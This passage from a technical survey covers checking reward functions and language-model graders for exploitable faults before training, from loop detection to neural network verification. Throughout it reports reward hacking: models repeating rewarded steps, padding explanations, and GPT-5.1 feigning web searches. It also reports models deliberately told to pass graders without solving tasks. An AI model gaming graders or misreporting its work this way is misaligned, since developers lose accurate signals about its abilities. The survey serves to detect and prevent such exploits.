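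The rule on hackable proxies has a different difficulty, because applying the theorem of Skalse and colleagues literally would flag almost every reward. A useful rule has to be more selective. Formalising the paper in Lean confirmed that the theorem on finite sets of policies needs at least three policies for a non-trivial example, which agrees with the correction by Bhamidipaty and colleagues.

### A dataset with known outcomes

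Sheridan also published the *Reward Failure Dataset* (Sheridan, 2026), a collection of cases to test the tool on. It contains 213 reward descriptions from 134 papers published between 1983 and 2025, and labels 135 as documented failures and 78 as sound designs. Of the 213 entries, 66 come from the tool's built-in examples, 27 from a catalogue of specification gaming by Victoria Krakovna, and 93 from other papers. The remaining 27 are rewards that GPT-4 wrote for a system called Eureka.

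Each entry records the reward sources, the kind of failure, and whether the fault lies in the reward's structure or appears only during training. It also gives a reason for every flag, so other researchers can dispute particular choices. One field shows how good the evidence is, with values including "unverified folklore".

No detection or false-alarm rates for the tool were available as of December 2026. The documentation and the dataset both cite a paper by Sheridan called *Catching Goodhart's Law Before Training*, under different subtitles, but the paper does not seem to be public. The dataset stores the tool's findings beside each label, so anyone can count how many of the 135 failures and how many of the 78 sound designs triggered a critical warning.

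Those counts would probably overstate how well the tool works, because Sheridan wrote the rules and also built the dataset, using cases whose outcomes were already known. Someone who has read about the boat in the lagoon will know to set the flag for respawning, but a designer preparing to train the boat for the first time may not. The same knowledge can affect how sound designs are encoded, because someone encoding the design of a robot that they know learned to walk can mark its bonus for staying alive as intentional.

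The 66 built-in examples are also a problem if Sheridan developed the rules with them in mind, and excluding them leaves 147 entries to test. In a fairer test, people who didn't know the results would write descriptions of unfamiliar rewards before anyone trained an agent. The rationale for each flag would help by showing them what standard to follow.

Even accurate error rates on this dataset would not be enough to predict how often the tool's warnings would be correct in everyday use, because 63% of the dataset's entries are failures. Suppose the tool caught 90% of faulty rewards and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. On the dataset, about 94% of its warnings would be correct. If only one new reward in ten had a fault, 100 rewards would produce nine correct warnings and nine false ones. Knox and colleagues report no such rates for their checks either, because they did not test whether rewards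 that failed more checks produced worse drivers.

### Declared blind spots

Sheridan lists several kinds of fault that the tool can't detect from a description of the reward:

- exploits of the physics simulator, such as a robot that hooks its legs together to move
- goals that generalise wrongly, as when an agent in the game CoinRun learns to go right instead of looking for the coin
- missing terms, for example one for balancing the currents in the coils of a fusion reactor
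- opponents that change during training, when agents learn by playing one another
- scores that depend on a whole episode, such as the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average excess return by its variability
- exploitation of a learned reward model.

For some of these, the tool prints a hint if the description fits a known pattern. Its hints also cover tasks with constraints and tasks where a reward depends on much earlier actions. A hint can prompt the designer to look for a fault, but it is not evidence that one exists.

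The tool misses the physics exploits because it has no model of the environment. A missing reward term is harder to catch, since even a perfect model would not show what the designer forgot to include. Knox and colleagues' questions about passengers, pedestrians and repair costs help more there, because a person can answer them from knowledge that is not in the reward.

The tool also takes the internal logic of each reward source as given. A program that marks a language model's answers as right or wrong would appear in the list as a single terminal reward of 1. The rules about loops and idling would not flag it, even if the program gave the full reward to an empty answer.

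## Graders for training language models: testing reward code

A grader is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Many papers call it a verifier. A maths grader typically finds the final answer in the model's text, converts it to a number, compares it with a stored answer, and returns 1 or 0. A grader for programming tasks runs the model's code against a set of tests.

In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

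As a language model writes an answer, each state is the text written so far. The text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state and there are no loops to find. The check has to search the possible answers instead, looking for false positives (wrong answers that the grader accepts) and false negatives (correct answers that it rejects). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, so a check can only try a selection.

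### Paid steps that a model can repeat

Loops become possible again when a grader rewards parts of a model's work, such as each reasoning step, tool call or subtask. The full text still never repeats, but the grader may use only part of it. If the grader doesn't record which steps it has already credited, the model can repeat a step and earn the credit again, like the delivery robot that kept picking up its coffee.

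Researchers documented several such cases in 2025 and 2026. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward when its critiques matched those of human reviewers. Late in training it began to produce identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for the final result fell. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes the same pattern with two kinds of reward for reasoning steps, where the reward climbed quickly as the text became repetitive and accuracy fell.

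A model can also exploit a reward that averages over steps by adding easy ones. In *ScalePRM* (2025), part of the reward depended on the share of steps the grader marked as correct, and models split simple operations into many small steps. A solution with one wrong step out of five scores 80% on such a measure, and adding 15 trivial correct steps raises the score to 95%.

GPT-5.1 had a related fault, though nothing indicates that it involved a loop. According to an OpenAI text that Jayjader quotes on a forum, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists using a calculator tool to avoid citations among the deceptive behaviours found in GPT-5.1.

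One repair is to cap the reward for repeated steps. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1, plus 1 for completing the task or −1 for failing. Ignoring a small formatting bonus, an agent that makes ten pointless calls and fails gets 0, while one that succeeds gets at least 1, so repeating calls is never worth more than completing the task. But an agent that needs only two calls can still raise its reward from 1.2 to 2 by making eight more.

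*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets a budget for tool calls instead. Its agents earned reward for covering the tool calls in a reference solution, so extra calls could raise the reward but never lower it. After the fix, an agent can make six calls when the reference solution has four, and it loses reward for any beyond that. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 when a grading model detects circular reasoning. The penalty doesn't grow with the number of repeats, so it works only if repetition can't earn more than 0.3 in partial credit.

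A developer can test for such faults before training by duplicating a rewarded step in a recorded run and grading the run again. The score shouldn't rise, and it should fall if the repetition does harm. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses this kind of edit and finds graders that fail to detect duplicate changes to an app's data.

### Reading the code

The weakest general method is to check the grader's code against a list of known faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives such a list, which includes maths graders that accept the first number anywhere in the text, tool-call graders that check which fields are present but not their values, and programming graders that accept printed text in place of a returned result.

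Reading a grader's code only raises suspicions of faults, so someone still has to run the grader to confirm them. In *Veritas* (2026), a language model reads a grader's code and writes answers that should expose the suspected faults. Running the grader on these answers confirmed at least one fault in 27 of 82 tasks. One grader compared five totals from a data-processing job but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

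*Veritas* also reports a version of the mutation test described for Dafny. The test removes one block of changes from a correct solution and grades what is left. In 36 of 106 programming tasks, the incomplete solution still received full marks.

### Fixed probes and simulated strategies

A tool called *rewardprobe* runs a grader on 30 fixed probes, such as empty answers and wrong answers in the right format. This takes less than a second. In another mode, the language model Claude writes ten answers to each task, each following a different strategy that a model might learn, and the tool compares their scores. Its documentation prints this scoreboard for a maths grader, based on five tasks:

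| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct and well formatted | 1.00 |
| Correct but wordy | 1.00 |
| Shortcut | 0.71 |
| Near miss | 0.29 |
| Right format only | 0.29 |
| Garbage | 0.18 |
| Correct but unformatted | 0.07 |

The tool outputs a warning that the shortcut earns 103% of what a correct answer earns. That figure seems to come from dividing the shortcut's reward, 0.71, by 0.69, the average for the three correct strategies. The unformatted answers lower that average, and a model that has learned the format earns 1.00 for a correct answer. If its wrong answers earn 0.29, like the near misses, then working the problem out earns more than the shortcut if the model is right more than about 59% of the time. The grader can therefore teach shortcuts on hard problems even if it is safe on easy ones.

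The last row shows a different fault. A model that hasn't yet learned the format earns less for a correct answer than for garbage.

The documentation counts lazy but correct answers among the strategies a developer wants a model to learn. But it also reports as a finding that one public maths grader gives such answers full marks, since this could let a model skip its reasoning.

Ray measured how many wrong answers different checks stopped. A tool-call grader that checked only for required fields accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name and the argument values cut this to 187, and three further checks cut it to zero. Ray wrote both the faulty graders and the wrong answers, so the result shows only that each check stops the fault it was designed for.

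Tests on existing software were harder to interpret. The validator jsonschema accepted none of Ray's 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with wrong values. The maths grader math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a fault depends on what the task requires. A stricter grader rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers.

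### Searching for a counterexample

hinanohart's *envfuzz* (2026) is a search for a counterexample. It runs scripted agents through a task before its developer publishes it. Three of them provide reference points by answering correctly, answering wrongly, or doing nothing. The others try four classes of exploit, such as ending early or collecting side rewards for keywords and length. If an exploit clearly raises the reward without doing the task, the tool blocks publication.

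A working exploit proves that the grader has a fault. If none works, the result means only "no exploit in this catalog" and is "never a safety proof", according to the documentation. The tool correctly classified all 12 of its bundled test environments, but these are synthetic and were built to exercise the same four classes. Its automated tests don't yet cover real environments.

Language models can search for exploits beyond a fixed catalogue. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents type commands into a terminal. They gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) each task's description but not the grader's code, and told them to pass the grader without solving the task.

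The attempts produced 4,848 passing runs. Some were honest solutions, so another language model judged each run and classified 75% as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no mistakes. In all, 323 tasks (16%) had at least one exploit. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set, 13 of 89 tasks did.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a higher rate of 22% (409 of 1,860 tasks). Both papers report 3,632 exploit runs, so they probably use the same runs but count the tasks differently.

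Such rates also depend on the attacker. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of 49 programming tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8% on average over three runs. Rajan compared every passing solution with the reference solution. When the attacker hadn't seen any of the reference, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix, perhaps because repairing a small bug can be the shortest way to pass the tests.

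Zhong and colleagues also used the search to repair graders. An attacker model looks for an exploit, a second model changes the grader to block it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that correct solutions still pass. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. Letting the attacker read the grader's code helps it target particular weaknesses. On one task, attackers without the code missed an exploit in 49 attempts, while attackers with the code found it twice.

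On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, the repairs cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%, but on Terminal-Bench they cut it only from 50% to 39%. Repairs can also create false negatives. For KernelBench, the researchers replaced the honest solver with a single reference solution to save compute, and the repaired grader silently blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference didn't use.

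### Replaying the untrained model's answers

A replay check tests the grader on answers from the model to be trained, because an attacker may find exploits that this model would never try. Before training, the developer samples answers from the model, scores them with the grader and with a stricter standard, and inspects the cases where the two disagree.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this predicts what happens in training. The programming tasks came with about three tests each, and a related project had written about 105 more per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from each model and calculated what share of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the models on the original tests.

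The replay was a good predictor of which tasks would reward faulty programs. For the main model, the rank correlation between a task's share before training and its share during training was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. On tasks the replay had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

But these errors did little measurable damage. On unseen tasks, models trained on the original tests had a pass rate only 0.20 percentage points lower than models trained on the extra ones. The share of rewarded programs that were faulty also stayed roughly constant during training. The models kept making mistakes they had made before training, and didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training lasted only 400 steps.

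Rare behaviour is harder to catch. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment that secretly rewarded a small model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and 47.7% after 100 steps. A sample of 16 stories would miss a behaviour this rare about 97% of the time. A developer would need nearly 1,900 stories for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

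Replay can also find false negatives. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trained an agent with a program that checks each tool call against a written security policy. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through this program before training, to confirm that the program doesn't reject anything the user asked for. Of 570 successful runs, 71 contained a call that the program would reject, and in 26 of those the rejected call was the action the user had requested.

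Yu trained with the faulty rules unchanged. The share of runs that broke the policy fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, but permitted money transfers also fell, from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. One faulty rule had rejected the only successful transfers in the training data, so the agent had no accepted example of a transfer to learn from. In a separate airline task, a similarly trained agent broke no rules about database changes because it made no changes in 60 runs.

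Recorded runs can also be used to test rewards for individual turns. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) initially gave a customer-service agent a reward of 0.3 for each call that only looked something up. In 5,952 recorded runs, these calls were no more common in successes than in failures, so the researchers reduced the reward to zero. Their first set of turn rewards produced a pass rate of 54%, compared with 68% for a reward based only on the outcome, but they attribute about 70% of that gap to a different learning rate.

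Developers also often sample a model's answers to select tasks that it sometimes passes. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) warns that this can select faulty tasks. An impossible task should have a pass rate of zero, but if a few attempts succeed through an exploit, it looks like a hard task worth training on. The project therefore requires evidence that each task has a valid solution and that its grader gives lower scores to doing nothing and to other degenerate strategies. In a later audit of 4,352 runs, the project confirmed four exploits, all on the same task.

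### Which grader errors training exploits

A replay check is only as reliable as the stricter standard it uses. Zhang examined the main model's rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found that only about 48% were actually wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a task where a program can calculate the true score exactly.

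Their model explains the decisions of access policies, which allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out which ones settle each decision. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. The researchers trained the same model for 150 steps on the exact grader and on seven kinds of faulty grader. The table shows one run for each of eight settings:

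| Grader | Its own score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Measures only recall | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.96 | 0.84 |
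| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The model's true score was 0.73 before training. The graders' own scores come from training, while the true scores come from policies the model hadn't seen, so the two differ even for the exact grader. On the same unseen policies, the second grader gave 0.94 when the true score was 0.67, and the recall grader gave 0.97 when the true score was 0.69.

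During training, models exploited both of these graders in the same way. Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for a true score of 0.8. One that cites eight features, including all three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a true score of about 0.55. Both faulty graders give the second explanation a higher score. A model that can't reliably identify which features matter can therefore raise its reward by citing more features. In the two runs with the second grader, the average number of citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6.

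The model did not exploit the other errors. The grader that checked only the decision almost always gave full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The missing rule and the confusion between related features changed the scores but rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on that order.

Random misreading lowered the true score as much as the exploited errors did. But the noisy grader also gave low scores, which would alert a developer to a problem, while the two exploited graders gave near-perfect scores.

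Arunkumar and colleagues predicted much of this before training by running each grader on explanations of known quality. They measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The selection error was 0.50 for the decision-only grader, 0.21 for the second grader in the table, 0.13 for recall, 0.14 for random misreading and 0.03 for the related features. They also recorded whether each grader scored explanations too high or too low on average, because recall and random misreading have similar selection errors but fail in different ways.

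The language-model grader was a useful test of the method. At the start of training it gave 0.88 when the true score was 0.73, so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. When they audited the grader on the training tasks, they found a selection error of only 0.09 and scores that were slightly too low on average, which suggested the model would not exploit it. Training on this grader worked about as well as training on the exact grader.

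The second grader again lowered the true score in all ten further runs with different software, although in three of them the loss was within two standard errors of zero. The losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Researchers can therefore use this kind of audit to predict that a grader will do harm, but not yet how much.

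The padding grew during training, while the faulty programs in Zhang's study did not become more common. One likely reason is that padding is a single behavior that earns reward on every question. The faulty programs varied more, and on the task that rewarded them most persistently, all 55 were different.

A check should therefore prioritize errors that reward more of something the model can easily produce, such as citations, reasoning steps or tool calls. The overall error rate matters less. The test for repeated steps works here too. A developer can add five irrelevant features to a correct but incomplete explanation and grade it again. The exact grader lowers the score, but the two exploited graders don't.

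## A learned progress reward: proving facts about a neural network

Most graders in the last section were programs whose code a developer could read, but a reward can also come from a neural network trained on examples or on people's judgments. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways of scoring a robot's behaviour, including networks that estimate how far a task has progressed. They find that rule-based scores can carry formal guarantees if the rules and measurements represent the task accurately, while a learned score's reliability depends on how well the network handles behaviour unlike its training data. Researchers usually validate learned scores by comparing them with human labels, training a policy on them, or trying to exploit them, but these methods prove nothing about behaviour that nobody has tried.

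The loop searches in earlier sections relied on a finite graph of states, but a network's inputs are often continuous, such as positions or pixel values. A network also has only numerical weights, without the named events of a reward machine, such as "picks up coffee". Each arrow in a graph is labeled with its reward, but finding the largest reward a network can give for a certain kind of move requires a search. We can still ask an exact question about loops.

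### A round trip on a line

Suppose a robot moves along a track from position 0 to a goal at position 1. A network has learned to reward progress. Its reward for moving from s to s′ is ReLU(s′ − s), where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Like the bicycle, the robot therefore earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away.

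If the robot moves a distance d and comes back, it earns

ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) = |d|.

Every round trip earns reward. To find this fault without listing the positions, a designer can ask whether any round trip between two positions earns more than a threshold ε.

The threshold ε can come from the task. If finishing is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, a two-step loop is exploitable only if its discounted gain per lap exceeds about 0.02, so 0.02 is a sensible value for ε.

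A neural network verifier can answer this question. Given a network, a range of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs, it either finds an input whose output meets the condition or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time. The round-trip question concerns a relational property because it compares two runs of the same network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) covers such properties. The older version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification questions, could not apply one network several times. Version 2.0 can, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

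### How a verifier bounds the reward

The simplest method calculates a range for each part of the network. If d lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(d) and ReLU(−d) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum by 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms can't both be positive. Splitting the range at 0 gives the correct bound. If d is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, and if d is positive, the reverse holds.

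A better method bounds each ReLU with a straight line. For d between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) is at most (d + 1)/2, and ReLU(−d) is at most (1 − d)/2. When we add these two lines, d cancels, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 1, with no need to split.

But linear bounds aren't always enough. Suppose the designer retrains the network so that a step back loses as much as a step forward earns. The reward is now ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d), which equals d, so every undiscounted round trip totals 0. The table shows each method's upper bound on the total for a round trip.

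| Reward for a move of d | True maximum | Intervals | Linear bounds | Linear bounds, split at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(d) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For the repaired network, linear bounds still allow a gain of 1 because they treat each ReLU separately. After the split, every ReLU is exactly linear on each side, and the terms cancel.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these ideas. It computes linear bounds through the network and adjusts their slopes to make them tighter. If the bounds don't settle the question, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and examines the two cases separately. It drops a case once the bounds rule out a counterexample there, and continues to split the others. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

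Guy Katz and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for solving linear constraints. It represents the network as linear equations plus a rule for each ReLU, and looks for values that satisfy the equations before it enforces all the rules. Suppose we want to know whether a round trip with the original reward can earn more than 1.5. The program might start with d = 0 and both ReLU outputs equal to 1, which breaks the rules. It then repairs the broken rules one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases if repairs alone don't work. If d is positive, the outputs must be d and 0, and if d is negative, they must be 0 and −d. Neither case allows a total above 1, so the round trip can't earn more than 1.5.

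### Why the general problem is hard

With either approach, the number of cases can double with every ReLU that the program has to split. Deciding whether any allowed input to a ReLU network can produce an output of a given kind is NP-complete. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) credits this result to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange. A positive answer is easy to check because, once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is linear and linear programming can find a suitable input.

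The hardness comes from a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Wurm constructs a network with one input for each variable. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses, and rounding any other input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output. The output can therefore equal the total number of clauses exactly when some choice of values satisfies them all.

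A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore prove that P = NP. We can't conclude from this how slow a verifier must be, and many networks are much easier than the worst case. Checking for round trips and loops of any fixed length stays within NP, because it only requires deciding whether certain inputs exist for a fixed network.

A developer might also ask whether some phrase raises the reward no matter what the rest of the answer contains. Wurm studies a similar question, whether one backdoor trigger works on all inputs. If the trigger comes from a finite alphabet, this problem is one complexity level above ordinary robustness, which concerns changes to a single input. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness queries can't settle it unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.

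### Longer loops

For a loop of k steps, the verifier needs k copies of the network and a description of the possible moves. If the robot can move at most 0.1 per step, the designer adds that condition, and the largest gain from a round trip falls from 1 to 0.1.

Checking round trips alone isn't enough, as the ring of six rooms showed. To check a full lap of that ring, a verifier would need six copies of the network. If each copy has 1,000 ReLUs that may need splitting, the combined problem has 6,000.

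A single query can cover loops of every length if the designer supplies a bounded function V that is at least as high as the return any policy can get from each state. The verifier has to prove that, for every possible move,

V(s) ≥ r(s, s′) + γV(s′).

Applying this inequality at each step of a run shows that no policy can earn more than V(s) from state s. Suppose the robot on the track can reach any position in one step, γ is 0.9, and the network gives the original reward. Then the function

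V(s) = 4.737 + ReLU(0.526 − s),

apart from rounding, satisfies the inequality. It gives a limit of about 5.26 from position 0, which is exactly what the robot earns by running back and forth between the ends forever. Going to the goal and staying there earns only 1.

For a complicated reward, the designer would probably have to train a second network to serve as V. If the proof fails, the fault may lie in V rather than the reward. In a similarly structured set of problems from the 2026 competition, a network serves as a certificate that a control system stays safe, and the verifier has to prove that the certificate is valid over the system's whole state space. Three tools solved all 12 problems, but the networks had only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and the systems had two to six state variables.

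A designer can also build the reward so that it can't have this fault. If the network computes only a bounded potential for potential-based shaping, looping brings no advantage, whatever the network's weights are. The task reward then has to come from somewhere else. *SMiLE* (2025) similarly enforces other properties, such as monotonicity, in the network itself. Its networks for monotonicity have no layer wider than 64 units.

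### How large a network can a verifier handle?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on four kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | What can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | the whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | each pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
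| Image generators joined to distance estimators | 500,000–68 million | five generator inputs, within small ranges | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | one pixel, several or all of them | 18 of 18 |

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. But that set excludes nearly all the problems with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On the other problems in the main track, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

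Current reward models are much larger. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studies ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The largest is about 200 times the size of VGG16. Like the networks in the vision transformer row, reward models for language are transformers, but even the smallest of the ten is more than 26,000 times the size of either network in that row.

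Parameter counts understate the gap, because most of the competition's image problems concern changes to a single image, while a proof that a reward has no exploitable loops would have to cover every state the agent can reach. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but only for small changes around particular inputs. It also multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor, chosen by comparing the results with sampled inputs and attacks, so its certificates are useful evidence but not strict proofs. Some certificates were wrong with a factor of 1.5, but the researchers found no errors in 450 tests with a factor of 2.

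For a robot that sees through a camera, the designer also has to specify which images are possible, because most combinations of pixel values are noise and a network may give them absurd rewards. Each image generator in the table turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image, so a verifier searches over five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. A designer could connect a similar generator to a progress reward and ask the round-trip question about distances. The proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so it could miss a fault that appears in unusual lighting.

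The verifier may also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, had none and came second. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a designer can reduce the risk by running two independent verifiers.

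### Proofs about learned rewards

*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) describes the closest method to a formal check of a learned reward. It applies to a process with a fixed list of states, such as the stages of a disease. Machine-learning models calculate the probabilities and rewards from features such as a patient's age. The method finds the highest and lowest possible discounted total reward over a range of feature values, such as all patients over 65.

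The program computes bounds on each model's output, uses them to bound the value of each state, and then passes the narrowed problem to a general solver. This can be up to 100 times faster than using a solver alone, but it works less well on deeper or wider networks. The process it analyzes has no actions, so the program could bound what a given policy earns from a learned reward, but it could not show that another policy would earn more by looping.

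*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses the proof language Lean to show that, under stated conditions, a reward model learned from preferences ranks outcomes consistently. For example, if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. Such a theorem can't rule out reward hacking, because any model that gives each answer a single number is consistent in this way, even if it gives the highest number to a useless answer.

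### Scoring every one-token answer

An exact result for a full-sized reward model is possible if the set of answers is small enough to try them all. Christian and colleagues asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. For one model with 2 billion parameters, the highest score was 4.562, for "LOVE", so it is certain that no other one-token answer to this question scores higher on that model.

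The full rankings showed faults that a small sample could have missed. Some tokens, including "depends", "impossible" and the obscure word "sonder", scored highly as both the best and the worst thing ever. A language model trained on such a reward could learn to give the same answer whatever the question. Many of the reward models also gave higher scores to common words. For the question about the worst thing ever, eight of the ten did so even after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was.

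These results don't carry over from one reward model to another. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love" and related words highest, and the other ranked "freedom" highest. The first gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words about violence, and the second mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. A developer who switches reward models therefore has to repeat the search. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same method, and its code is public.

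The method becomes impractical for longer answers. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a computer that scores 10,000 answers per second, scoring every one-token answer takes 26 seconds, every two-token answer 76 days, and every three-token answer about 53,000 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search guided by the network's gradients. Such a search can find high-scoring text, but it can't show that nothing scores higher.

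Developers could still use the exhaustive search on part of a longer answer. They could take a recorded wrong answer, add each possible token to the end, and see whether any raises the score sharply. That would find every one-token trigger at the end of that answer, but not triggers of several tokens.

### Turning the network back into a graph

For a reward with only a few continuous inputs, a program can divide the states into cells and draw an arrow for each possible move between cells. It labels each arrow with an upper bound on the network's reward, then runs Karp's algorithm. This proves an upper bound on the average reward of a loop of any length.

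The division into cells adds an error. Under the repaired progress reward, every loop actually totals 0, but if the track is divided into ten cells, a robot can move forward by up to 0.1 without leaving its cell, so the arrow from that cell to itself is labeled 0.1. The program doesn't account for the robot eventually running out of room, so it reports a possible gain of 0.1 per step. With 100 cells, the reported gain falls to 0.01. But a state with six variables, each divided into 100 parts, would need a trillion cells.

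A learned automaton can be much smaller. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a reward machine from recorded observations and rewards, without specifying its events or transitions in advance. One network assigns each observation to one of five symbols, which serve as events. A table of probabilities determines how each symbol changes the machine's state, and another table predicts the reward in each state. A temperature setting pushes the transition probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the result approaches an ordinary reward machine. Even with 30 states, the machine has only 150 transitions, so Bellman–Ford can search it almost instantly.

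Dewidar and Umili designed the machine to help agents learn, and agents that used it generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary memory network. Better performance doesn't show the machine describes the reward correctly. They also set the number of symbols to the true number, which a designer would rarely know. Delgrange warns that learned reward machines can become extremely large, which makes them hard to verify.

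A designer could fit a similar machine to a trained reward network by having the network score recorded or random sequences of moves. This still counts as a static check because no policy has to be trained on the reward. But the machine only approximates the network. If its predicted reward can be wrong by 0.02 per step, a six-step loop that appears to total 0 may earn 0.12. Tests on recorded runs usually measure the average error, while training tends to lead an agent to the places where the error is largest. If the recordings don't include a loop, the data doesn't determine the machine's prediction for it.

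When the search finds a positive loop, the designer can run the same sequence of moves through the original network and add up the rewards. If the total is positive and the agent can make those moves, the loop is real, regardless of the automaton's errors. If the search finds nothing, the designer can't rule out loops without a proven limit on the automaton's error for every possible input, and proving that limit requires verifying the original network.

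## The CriticHack robot study: predicting exploitation of a learned reward

When a reward network is too large to verify, a developer can still score what the initial policy does before training, as in the replay checks for graders. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *CRITICHACK* and used the scores to predict which mistakes training would make more common. Their check is still static because it runs the initial policy without training anything.

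### Opening the wrong drawer

In one task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, this counts as a wrong-object failure. In the other task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a near-red or blue cube nearby as a decoy. Stacking the decoy is the wrong-object failure.

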